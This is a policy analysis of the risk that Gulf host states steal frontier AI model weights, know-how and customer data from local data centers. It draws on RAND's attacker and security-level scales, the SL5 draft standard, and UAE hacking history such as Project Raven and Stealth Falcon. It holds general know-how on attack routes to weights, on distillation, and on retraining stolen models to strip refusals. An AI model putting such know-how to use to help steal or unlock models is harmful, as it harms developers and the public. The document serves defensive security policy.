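# Model weight theft and espionage risk at AI data centers in autocratic states

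## Model weights, frontier clusters and what is being built in the Gulf

A finished AI model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a large file of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each part of the model acts on the next, and they contain everything the model has learned. Anyone who copies the file and has the computers to run it can use the model.

Developers keep model weights in data centers, and most of the big ones are in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, put the American share of the world's high-performance AI computing at around 75 percent in 2025. Some of the next big sites will be in the Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, both governed by unelected ruling families, are planning gigawatts of AI data center capacity with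 American companies. The host state, meaning the government on whose territory a data center stands, controls the police and the borders around it and may want what is inside. How the host state could get at the weights, whether it would try, and how much the location adds to the risk developers already run at home are separate questions, but they all depend on what is physically in the building.

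### What there is to steal

The size of a weight file is roughly the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. A trillion weights take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone may download, has 671 billion weights, most of them stored at one byte, and its file is roughly 700 gigabytes. The leading American labs mostly don't publish these numbers, but a reasonable guess is that their best models are one to several terabytes. A portable drive can hold that much, while the data center that houses the model may cost tens of billions of dollars.

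A copy of a model's weights behaves exactly as the original does, because it consists of the same numbers. The thief pays nothing for the training run, the earlier failed experiments or the researchers' salaries. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove the refusals that the developer built in, and the developer can neither see what the copy does nor switch it off. These gains outweigh the real disadvantages of lacking the software that runs the model efficiently, the people who know its quirks, and the next version, which may make the stolen one look dated within a year. The thief also needs chips. Serving millions of customers takes a great many, but a government that wants the model for its own intelligence service could make do with far fewer. Copying a file, unlike stealing a chip, leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft for months, or ever.

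Data centers train models and run them, and both require the weights to be on site. In training, a cluster of chips works through enormous amounts of text, code and images over weeks or months. The model predicts what comes next, and the cluster adjusts the weights after each batch to make the next prediction slightly better. Chips fail along the way, so engineers save the weights to storage at intervals, and a training site accumulates a series of copies, from partly trained to final. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The weights no longer change, but they have to be in the memory of the chips running the model, because every word of output is calculated using them. A large model usually spreads over many chips, and a busy service runs many copies at once.

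A company that trains its models in Texas and uses Abu Dhabi only to serve customers still has its weights in Abu Dhabi. It also has a commercial reason to choose that arrangement. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that users notice delay, so inference works better close to them, while a training run can be located almost anywhere with enough power. Brookings adds that labs also run inference for their own research. A site that does this work may hold unreleased models.

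Brookings lists specialized chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights as the high-value assets in an AI data center. Setting aside chip smuggling leaves three targets, which differ in where they are and who would want them.

The weights are the most compact target and the most complete, since they work as they are.

Training data is bulkier and varies in value. Much of it comes from the public web, where a state can collect it for itself; the valuable part is what the developer bought, commissioned or generated. Some developers also train on customer data, meaning the questions, documents and code that people send to the model. A security service may find this data more interesting than the model. It is present at any data center that processes customer requests, even one running a model too old to be worth stealing.

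Research know-how is the training code, the settings that worked and the notes on what failed. Some of it is stored on the cluster as software, and some exists only in engineers' heads. Stolen weights give a thief one model, but a thief with the know-how and enough chips could build the next one. A site that only serves finished models needs very little of this know-how, which is the best security argument for keeping training at home.

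### What "autocratic" means here

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, scores 179 countries every year on a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. The index combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, independent courts, the rule of law and civil liberties. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives these 2025 scores for the three Gulf states with the largest AI ambitions, with the United States for comparison.

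| Country | Liberal Democracy Index | Rank of 179 | Liberal component alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 0.09 | 151 | 0.35 |
| UAE | 0.08 | 155 | 0.26 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 | 167 | 0.18 |
| United States | 0.57 | 51 | 0.75 |

The gap between Qatar and the UAE is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so their relative order is not meaningful. Saudi Arabia ranks last in the world on elections alone, and Qatar ranks second to last. Nord and colleagues class Saudi Arabia as a closed autocracy, the least democratic of their four regime types, and count the Gulf monarchies among the most autocratic countries in the world. The American score has dropped sharply, from 0.75 in a single year, but is still about seven times the UAE's.

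For a data center, the last column matters more than elections. A company that receives an improper order from an American agency can go to a judge, leak to a newspaper or call a senator. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) rates the country "Not Free", with 18 out of 100 overall, zero out of four for an independent judiciary and zero for free media. It notes that all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with seven hereditary rulers. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* gives the kingdom 9 out of 100 and describes a monarchy that relies on pervasive surveillance to stay in power.

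The scores on both indexes show that little inside these countries would stop a ruler who decided to take model weights from a local data center. Neither index measures skill at espionage or hostility to the United States. The UAE, for example, hosts American troops.

### The sites

American labs are looking abroad partly because data centers face opposition at home. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. Speed is another reason. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes around 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, though the UAE figure does not account for the war with Iran. In their financial model, a year's delay costs the owner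 more than a doubling of the electricity price would.

The biggest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described 5 gigawatts of capacity on 10 square miles, within 2,000 miles of nearly half the world's population. G42, the Emirati state's favored AI company, is building the campus and operates it with several US companies, and the computing is for American cloud giants and other approved providers. Who owns and runs each layer matters a good deal for security, as does who controls G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser, according to a September 2026 Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center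 plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of that campus. It is named after Stargate, the venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building AI infrastructure in the United States. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models.

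In Saudi Arabia the builder is Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman set up in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The Saudi business daily الاقتصادية (Al-Eqtisadiah) describes Humain's plans in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article on how Gulf data center projects are going ahead despite the war. Qatar is further behind. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer for the Middle East Institute, describes Qai, a new state-backed Qatari company that is to invest in infrastructure at home and abroad.

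American companies also run older cloud regions in the Gulf, which are groups of ordinary data centers from which they rent out computing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has regions in the UAE and Bahrain, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle run others.

| Site | Size | Partners | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW planned | G42 with US companies | First phase under construction; the rest likely to move to other locations |
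| Stargate UAE, part of the campus | 1 GW planned, $30 billion | G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank | First 200 MW due in 2026 |
| Humain, several sites in Saudi Arabia | More than 6 GW planned | PIF; outside investors sought | Seeking an initial $2.5 billion; on schedule, according to the company |
| Google–PIF AI hub, Saudi Arabia | No figure | Google, PIF | Agreed in 2024 |
| AWS in the UAE and Bahrain | No figure | Amazon | In operation, but still disrupted in September 2026 after Iranian strikes |

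Most of these gigawatts have yet to be built. On October 26, 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE as expected before the end of the year. The full campus would be very large even by industry standards. It could use as much power as a quarter of current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

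A frontier cluster is a site large enough to train or run the most capable current models. The first phase in Abu Dhabi would surely be large enough to run them, but it is borderline for training. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider a 100-megawatt site large but no longer of frontier-training scale. They estimate that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts in December 2025. The first phase in Abu Dhabi would match that a year later, but American sites have kept growing in the meantime. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that American sites dominate the research group Epoch AI's count of more than 60 giant AI data centers running or under construction in July 2026. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would hold roughly half a million chips of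 the same generation, which would certainly be enough for a lab to train a leading model.

### Is a frontier model there today?

Nobody has publicly shown that a developer trained a frontier model in a Gulf data center. Gulf developers have made their own models, such as the Emirati Falcon series and Humain's Arabic model ALLaM, but the host states have little reason to steal those.

It is less clear where companies run these models for users. Cloud companies sell access to leading models through their regional data centers, but they can also pass a request from Dubai to chips on another continent, so a model can be on a region's price list without its weights being stored there. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported in November that OpenAI had signed agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, state investors and energy companies,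 while funds from the region were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. These deals don't settle where the weights are either, because an Abu Dhabi ministry can use ChatGPT while the weights stay in the United States.

The most valuable weights, then, are probably either not in the Gulf yet or there only as released models on cloud servers. That could change soon after Stargate UAE starts operating. If Ellison's description is right, its purpose is to serve the most advanced models to Emirati customers.

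### The war, and a campus in pieces

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has changed what the UAE intends to build. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed structural damage, a loss of power and, according to Brookings, water damage from its fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its construction site on a map. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

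On September 11 Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly redrawing the plan. Four of its sources said the single campus would likely become a network of data centers across the country. Construction of the first phase would continue in Abu Dhabi, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Officials were considering putting other facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also included drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power.

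All of this comes from six anonymous officials and executives, and Reuters could not determine how close the Emirati authorities were to a final plan. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, relies on Reuters for the same account. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the specifics were under continuous review, which is a weak denial. The Emirati authorities are probably moving toward dispersal, but the number and location of the sites are unknown.

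The war has not stopped the projects. Work on the Abu Dhabi campus continued after the state-backed companies took measures to protect their workers at the height of the fighting, according to الاقتصادية. Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie modeled two war scenarios. Returns in the UAE were about 1.7 percent below those in the United States in a short war with a six-month delay, and 7.8 percent below in a long war with a year's delay and more expensive insurance. An investor could tolerate either outcome, though the Carnegie team warns that good data on the war's effects is scarce.

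The redesign both helps and hurts the security of the weights. An underground hall with two entrances is easier to watch than a sprawling campus. But protecting the building from drones doesn't reduce the risk from technicians with authorized access, and a network of sites needs more technicians, guards and contractors than a single site, who all need vetting. If a lab trained one model across several of these sites, the cables between them would carry updates to the weights across Emirati territory. Air defenses also bring soldiers close to the sites, and many of them would probably be the host state's.

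Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that some data center developers in the Middle East have already changed their rules on in-person work for safety reasons, and that the war may make it harder to attract engineers and construction managers. An American company that cannot persuade its own staff to move to a site on Iran's target list will have to run it remotely or hire whoever is already in the country.

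## How protection against weight theft is measured

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, sorted possible thieves into five grades by their resources, and estimated how well each grade could carry out each attack. They also described five matching levels of defense, which developers refer to when they promise "SL3" or "SL4". But RAND built the scale with foreign thieves in mind, and at a data center in Abu Dhabi the thief could be the Emirati government itself.

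### Attackers and defenses

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defenses by security level (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL3 can probably stop an attacker at OC3, and the other levels correspond in the same way.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Some defenses at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 | SL1: a cloud provider's standard protections, multifactor login |
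| OC2: professionals after easy targets | One capable hacker, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one employee with access | $1 million | SL3: copy-resistant software for all work on the weights, an insider threat program |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year | $10 million | SL4: weights encrypted even in use, hardware limits on output |
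| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5: a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

Each budget covers a single operation and excludes what the attacker already has. An intelligence service that has collected software flaws for a decade spends very little to use one more. States first appear at OC4, with legal cover and the power to intercept communications. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 operations of this kind a year. They cite a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states give the highest priority.

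OC3 includes both a disgruntled engineer and a criminal hacking group because defending against either costs about the same, although the engineer has almost no budget and already has access. A state that recruits the engineer combines that access with the resources of OC4.

Each level adds to the defenses of the level below. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of what any careful tech company does. At SL3 the defenders assume that the attacker may already be inside, so they let few people work with the weights. At SL4 they stop trusting software for the critical jobs and rely on hardware, including confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but says more cautiously that an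 SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, which others considered unnecessary or impossible.

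The levels are benchmarks, not certifications, so a company that says it has reached SL3 may be relying on its own assessment. In a separate study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards, RAND lists verification and enforcement among the four things a working regime needs.

### What the scores mean

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from AI companies and six government security specialists. It kept an attack on the list if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for real cases that were not public. The experts then scored each attack's chance of success for each grade of attacker, in steps of 20 percentage points from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent).

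The scores are for attacks on an average tech company at SL1, not a frontier lab. An attack counts as successful if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't steal them. The scores also take into account whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk. Bribery's score of 4 for an OC3 attacker therefore doesn't mean that a gang has a 60 to 80 percent chance of buying a model.

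The scores also date from 2024. RAND marked several attacks as likely to change quickly, and AI has since become a hacking tool. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues warn in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that it helps attackers find flaws and launch attacks on a larger scale. If so, the scores for the weaker grades are probably too low by now, at least for attacks on software. AI tools would also help a government that has money but only moderate hacking skills.

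### What gets cheaper for a host state

In their framework, Nevo and colleagues mostly assume that a state attacker is a foreign government trying to copy the weights unnoticed. They warn that security is significantly harder than their analysis implies if an organization is in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

The paper doesn't give separate scores for an attacker that also governs the place where the data center is. The table below lists the paper's nine categories with one example from each, and the last column is a judgment about what changes in that case.

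| Category (number of attacks) | Example | Score for OC3 / OC4 / OC5 | Cheaper for the host state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Finding a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed | 4 / 5 / 5 | No. The flaw is the same from any country |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Tricking staff into giving up a login | 5 / 5 / 5 | Hardly. Strangers do this by email |
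| Undermining the access control system (4) | Code flaws in that system | 2 / 3 / 4 | No |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 3 / 5 / 5 | Only if the spare copy is in the country |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Distillation, or training an imitation on a model's answers | 2 / 2 / 3 | No. Any customer can ask questions |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 / 4 / 5 | Yes. The cables cross its territory |
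| Unauthorized physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 / 2 / 4 | Yes. It commands the police and the army |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Going through vendors that hold information | 2 / 3 / 4 | Partly. It can lean on local contractors, but not on a chip factory in Taiwan |
| Human intelligence (5) | Extortion | 4 / 4 / 5 | Yes. It has legal power over everyone who lives there |

Hosting the data center gives a state an advantage in four categories, which contain 18 of the 38 attacks. The other 20 are mostly ordinary hacking, which works about as well against a data center in Texas as against one in Abu Dhabi. Strong defenses in one category don't make up for weak defenses in another, because a thief may need only one successful attack.

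The host government's advantage is largest in the attacks that are hardest for everyone else. In RAND's scores, nine attacks are nearly infeasible for all attackers up to OC3 and become feasible only for states (the report's text says eight). Four of the nine are physical: getting past the building's access controls, breaking into protected hardware, an armed break-in and a military takeover. Two are human: planting an agent among the job applicants and putting pressure on the company as a whole. Another is the side-channel attack, in which a spy, often close by, works out secrets from signals such as a machine's stray radio emissions. For most of these, a foreign service needs years of preparation and a willingness to take risks, while a host government already has people in place.

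In the extreme case, military takeover, the experts gave even an OC5 attacker only a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, presumably because it would have to invade. The host's soldiers are already in the country, so the political consequences deter them rather than any defense the developer could install.

RAND ranks attackers on a single scale that combines money, hacking skill and physical power, and each grade includes every capability of the grades below it. This scale fits host states poorly. A Gulf government could be an OC4 attacker or weaker over the internet and still be able to take physical actions at the site that RAND expects only from OC5 attackers. A site that merits an SL4 rating against remote spies may therefore merit a much lower one against its host government.

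The scores are also least certain here. RAND's experts mostly agreed about hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and wiretaps. They also disagreed more about states than about criminals.

### The SL5 standard

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve until developers created some of the defenses, which might take five years. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that started work in March 2025, wants to have them ready by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could then move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), is based on RAND's level and is meant to defend against the same OC5 attacker. It sets requirements for buildings, chips and staff, starting with those that take years to arrange.

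The draft is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own research, whose best models may be worth more used internally than sold. The lab would train and run them on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that run only approved and signed code. Each enclave must be in a single facility, with a physical limit on how much data can leave it. Larger transfers go on encrypted drives. People who enter the protected rooms without an escort need the highest of five clearance tiers and must work in pairs. The rooms are subject to a version of the rules that US intelligence agencies use for handling secrets.

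This design doesn't suit Stargate UAE, because a network with no outside connections can't serve customers as the campus is supposed to. Nevo and colleagues also judged in 2024 that nobody could protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable states, so the models that answer Emirati requests will probably have SL4 protection at best. Splitting the campus into several sites could make training harder. Thiergart and colleagues think training one model across distant facilities may be infeasible under their rules, because the updates would have to travel on physical drives.

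The drafters do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help, or whether encrypted long-distance links would withstand a determined state. The chips are not ready either, because Nvidia's Blackwell generation still depends on the computer's main processor for part of its memory protection, and commercial makers do not design their confidential computing to withstand physical attacks. An American lab can partly compensate for the lack of physical protection with guards and fences, but in the Gulf the state that might attempt the theft has authority over the guards.

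### Know-how and training data

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to know-how, meaning the techniques and design choices that make models better or cheaper. This know-how is valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

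Weights are easier to protect than know-how, mainly because they are large and few people need to read them. A developer can keep a file of several terabytes on a few machines and monitor them for unusually large transfers out. Engineers can do most of their work on the model through software that never shows them the whole file. Know-how is spread across code, chat messages, slides and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas can be stated briefly. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

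The new report lists 44 attacks in the same nine categories. Six are new, including eavesdropping on offices, reading over someone's shoulder and getting information from former employees. The report also merges, drops and splits older entries. These changes increased the number of attacks in the four categories that favor a host state from 18 to 29 and reduced the number in the other five from 20 to 15.

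Know-how has its own levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and a developer may reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how only at level 2. ISL5 is hard to imagine at a normal company, since it involves a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

Little of this know-how needs to be in the Gulf as long as the sites there only run finished models. But if a lab moves training or research to Abu Dhabi, it also brings the know-how, which is harder to protect than the weights, to a place where the host has better tools for taking it.

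Training data falls in between, and neither RAND report sets levels for it. Like weights, it is bulky. Nevo and colleagues mention a rumor that the data for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, came to more than 10 terabytes. A thief who wanted all of it would have to move even more data than for the weights. But other people have copies of whatever came from the web or commercial suppliers. Customer data is valuable even in small pieces. Under a limit on outgoing data that would make a terabyte of weights take months to steal, a minister's conversation with a chatbot could still get out in a second.

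### Where developers stand

The leading developers have promised only modest protection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a security standard meant to protect against criminals, ordinary insiders and untargeted state hacking, but not against states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels directly and went as high as SL4, for models that could automate AI research.

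Outside estimates are vague but broadly agree. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues listed urgent measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and setting up insider threat programs. Most were feasible within about a year, but no frontier developer had fully implemented them all. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most frontier developers might already meet the lower levels for know-how and could probably begin on ISL3.

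The security measures that experts still want built also give a clue to how well labs are protected now. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research to rank the priorities for AI security. A national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs, so they have some interest in a long list. But RAND includes confidential computing in SL4, and developers would be unlikely to rank it so high if they had already installed it everywhere. The best labs are probably near SL3, and better than that in some areas, but none has publicly shown that it has reached SL4.

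A lab that has SL3 protection at home can't expect a higher level at a site in Abu Dhabi. RAND defines SL3 as protection that stops criminals and lone insiders but not a competent intelligence service. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both have intelligence services that can afford an OC4 operation.

### The record of thefts

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. However, Nevo and colleagues count one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online soon after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both leaks came from copies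 the developer had given to others, not from a break-in at its own data center.

Attackers can use distillation to imitate a model without stealing its weights. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the three US agencies said six Chinese AI companies had used distillation on a large scale to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND's experts had given attackers below OC5 at most a 40 percent chance of succeeding with this method. That estimate now looks low, although we can't judge how good the imitations are from the scale of the campaigns. Distillation works from anywhere with an internet connection, so putting a data center in the Gulf adds little to this risk.

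The lack of confirmed thefts is evidence that criminals have not stolen model weights, since they tend to sell or publish what they steal. It is much weaker evidence that states have not. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by such groups last for years before anyone finds them.

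## What Gulf security services can do in cyberspace

The UAE and Saudi Arabia can afford an OC4 operation, but it is less clear whether their services could carry one out, because getting into a well-defended network and staying there unnoticed takes experience. Both countries started building their cyber programs late. *Firewalls and Fault Lines* (2025), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war center, calls these programs "mature" but adds that they relied heavily on Western firms, foreign contractors and, at times, former intelligence officers. Israel and Iran developed theirs largely in-house.

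### Project Raven and Karma

In 2009 the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help set up the National Electronic Security Authority (NESA), its version of the US National Security Agency. CyberPoint's State Department license let it collect information from communications systems inside and outside the UAE but did not let it target Americans. The company sent more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives, and their work became known as Project Raven. Reuters uncovered the project in 2019 with the help of nine former team members. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio 2021), which summarizes the Reuters investigation, reports that new recruits first heard that the work was defensive and then, in a later briefing, that its real purpose was offensive hacking for NESA. The team first targeted the Islamic State, then foreign governments, reporters and human rights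 activists.

David Evenden, who left the NSA for CyberPoint in 2014, described his work for the UAE in Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program*. The Emiratis asked his team to find out whether Qatar was funding terrorists. After the team found that it could get into many Qatari ministries and other sensitive networks, the Emiratis then also asked which flights the Qatari royal family was taking and whether Qatar had bribed FIFA officials to get the 2022 World Cup. The team collected emails between Michelle Obama, then First Lady, and a member of the Qatari royal family. It also put malware on new laptops and repackaged them as gifts for visiting foreign leaders, and some of the laptops sent signals back to the team.

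CyberPoint's chief executive, Karl Gumtow, has long insisted that the employees did only defensive work and that any hacking was rogue activity. Many of the employees have since given accounts that are hard to reconcile with his.

When some of the Americans began to object, the UAE moved the project to an Emirati company, DarkMatter, at the end of 2015. Evenden quit, but others stayed for salaries that could exceed $200,000 for an analyst and approach $500,000 for a manager. The Intercept (2016), citing several unnamed sources, reported that DarkMatter was building a powerful team for offensive operations. In 2018, its founder, Faisal Al Bannai, denied that the company did any offensive hacking or stockpiled zero-days.

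The team's best-known tool was Karma, which broke into iPhones without the owner clicking on anything. Reuters reported in 2019 that operators used it on hundreds of people in 2016 and 2017, including the emir of Qatar, a senior Turkish official and a Yemeni Nobel laureate. The operators took photos, emails, text messages and location data.

American prosecutors later confirmed much of this. In September 2021 three former managers of the team, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, agreed to pay a combined $1,685,000 to settle criminal charges. The Justice Department's account, in HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M*, covers hacking for the benefit of the UAE government from 2016 to 2019 and describes two versions of Karma, built within 18 months. A software update in September 2016 made the first much less useful, so the team built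 Karma 2 around a different flaw. The FBI warned the phones' maker in the summer of 2017, and the company released a fix that August. Phones still running older software remained vulnerable after each update.

The three men had to cut all ties with Emirati intelligence. They did not dispute the prosecutors' facts, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *3 former U.S. officials charged in United Arab Emirates hacking scheme*, so their case is by far the strongest evidence on any Gulf hacking unit. But it also shows how much the UAE depended on imports. Van Grack and Folio point out that the defendants arranged for DarkMatter to buy zero-click exploits from two US companies. The team itself turned the exploits into a working system and ran it, which takes real skill, though less than finding the flaws.

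### DarkMatter's successors and ToTok

The DarkMatter name has since disappeared. *UAE defence group CEO Faisal Al Bannai sells cyber-consultancy DarkMatter* reports that Al Bannai agreed to sell the company to private equity firms and became chief executive of EDGE, a defense group of 25 companies. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, another Emirati company, Digital14, took over DarkMatter in 2021 and is now called Katim. Digital14 then became part of EDGE. EDGE Group describes Katim's business as secure phones, networks and satellite communications, and lists a sister company, Beacon Red, that provides intelligence training and "advanced cyber solutions". Nobody has publicly shown where DarkMatter's offensive team went.

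G42, which is building the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, backs CPX, a large Emirati security company that bought the AI security firm spiderSilk (Middle East AI News, *UAE cybersecurity firm CPX acquires AI innovator spiderSilk*). G42 also had a stake in ToTok, a free messaging app that spread quickly in 2019 in the UAE, which blocks most internet calls. That December, The New York Times reported that the Emirati government used the app to follow its users' conversations, movements and contacts, according to American officials familiar with a classified assessment. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their stores, and its makers denied that it was a spying tool. The Associated Press then found company records that listed G42 as ToTok's sole shareholder, and reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had previously run a DarkMatter subsidiary.

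ToTok is weak evidence of hacking skill. A technical analysis for the Times found no hidden malware in the app, whose users had agreed to share their contacts and location. The government could block competing apps and wait for people to install ToTok, so it didn't need to break into anything.

### Stealth Falcon

Security researchers have followed a hacking group called Stealth Falcon for a decade, and most of them think it works for the UAE. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified it in *Keep Calm and (Don’t) Enable Macros* (2016). In November 2015 Rori Donaghy, a British journalist who had written about leaked Emirati emails, received an invitation from a fake organization to join a panel of human rights experts. The document that came with the invitation contained spyware. Citizen Lab traced the operation back to 2012 and found 27 people whom the group had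 targeted on Twitter, 24 of them with obvious links to the UAE. The Emirati authorities had arrested, sought or convicted at least six of the targets.

None of this proves who was paying. Citizen Lab's director wrote in *A Stealth Falcon Quietly Snatches Its Twitter Prey* that there was no "smoking gun", only circumstantial evidence that "strongly suggests" the UAE. Later reporting strengthened the case by showing that Project Raven also spied on Donaghy. The Slovak security company ESET, on its research site WeLiveSecurity, treats Stealth Falcon and Project Raven as two names for the same group. If that is correct, the group's later operations show how well the Emirati unit has done without its former American managers.

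Stealth Falcon's tools seem to have become much better between 2015 and 2023. In 2015 the attackers needed Donaghy to open a Word document and enable its macros, and part of their code was two years out of date. ESET's *UAE-linked Stealth Falcon spies with sophisticated new backdoor on its neighbors* (2023) describes Deadglyph, a modular spying program that ESET found in the systems of a Middle Eastern government body. Someone had also uploaded from Qatar a related sample to a public malware database.

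In March 2025, Stealth Falcon tried to break into a large Turkish defense company with a Windows zero-day, according to Check Point Research's *CVE-2025-33053, Stealth Falcon and Horus* (2025). Microsoft fixed the flaw on June 10. Check Point attributed the attack to the group based on its code, servers and choice of targets, which also included government and defense organizations in Qatar, Egypt and Yemen, but didn't name a sponsoring state. It found that the attackers had written their own spyware and were familiar with the products of 17 security vendors. Another of their tools steals credentials from a domain controller, the server that manages logins for a whole Windows network, and would be of little use to a spy who only wanted one person's messages.

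The same operation still relied on someone opening a disguised file, and a programming error made the malware try to shut down two programs that don't exist.

### Spyware bought from abroad

The UAE has also bought from most of the big spyware companies. Leaked files from Hacking Team, an Italian vendor, showed that an Emirati client had a license to infect and monitor 1,100 devices at once. Citizen Lab found that the client apparently worked under the office of Sheikh Tahnoun, the national security adviser who now controls G42.

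Emirati agencies bought Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. A London judge found in 2021 that agents of Dubai's ruler had used it on the phones of his former wife and her lawyers. The ruler denied it.

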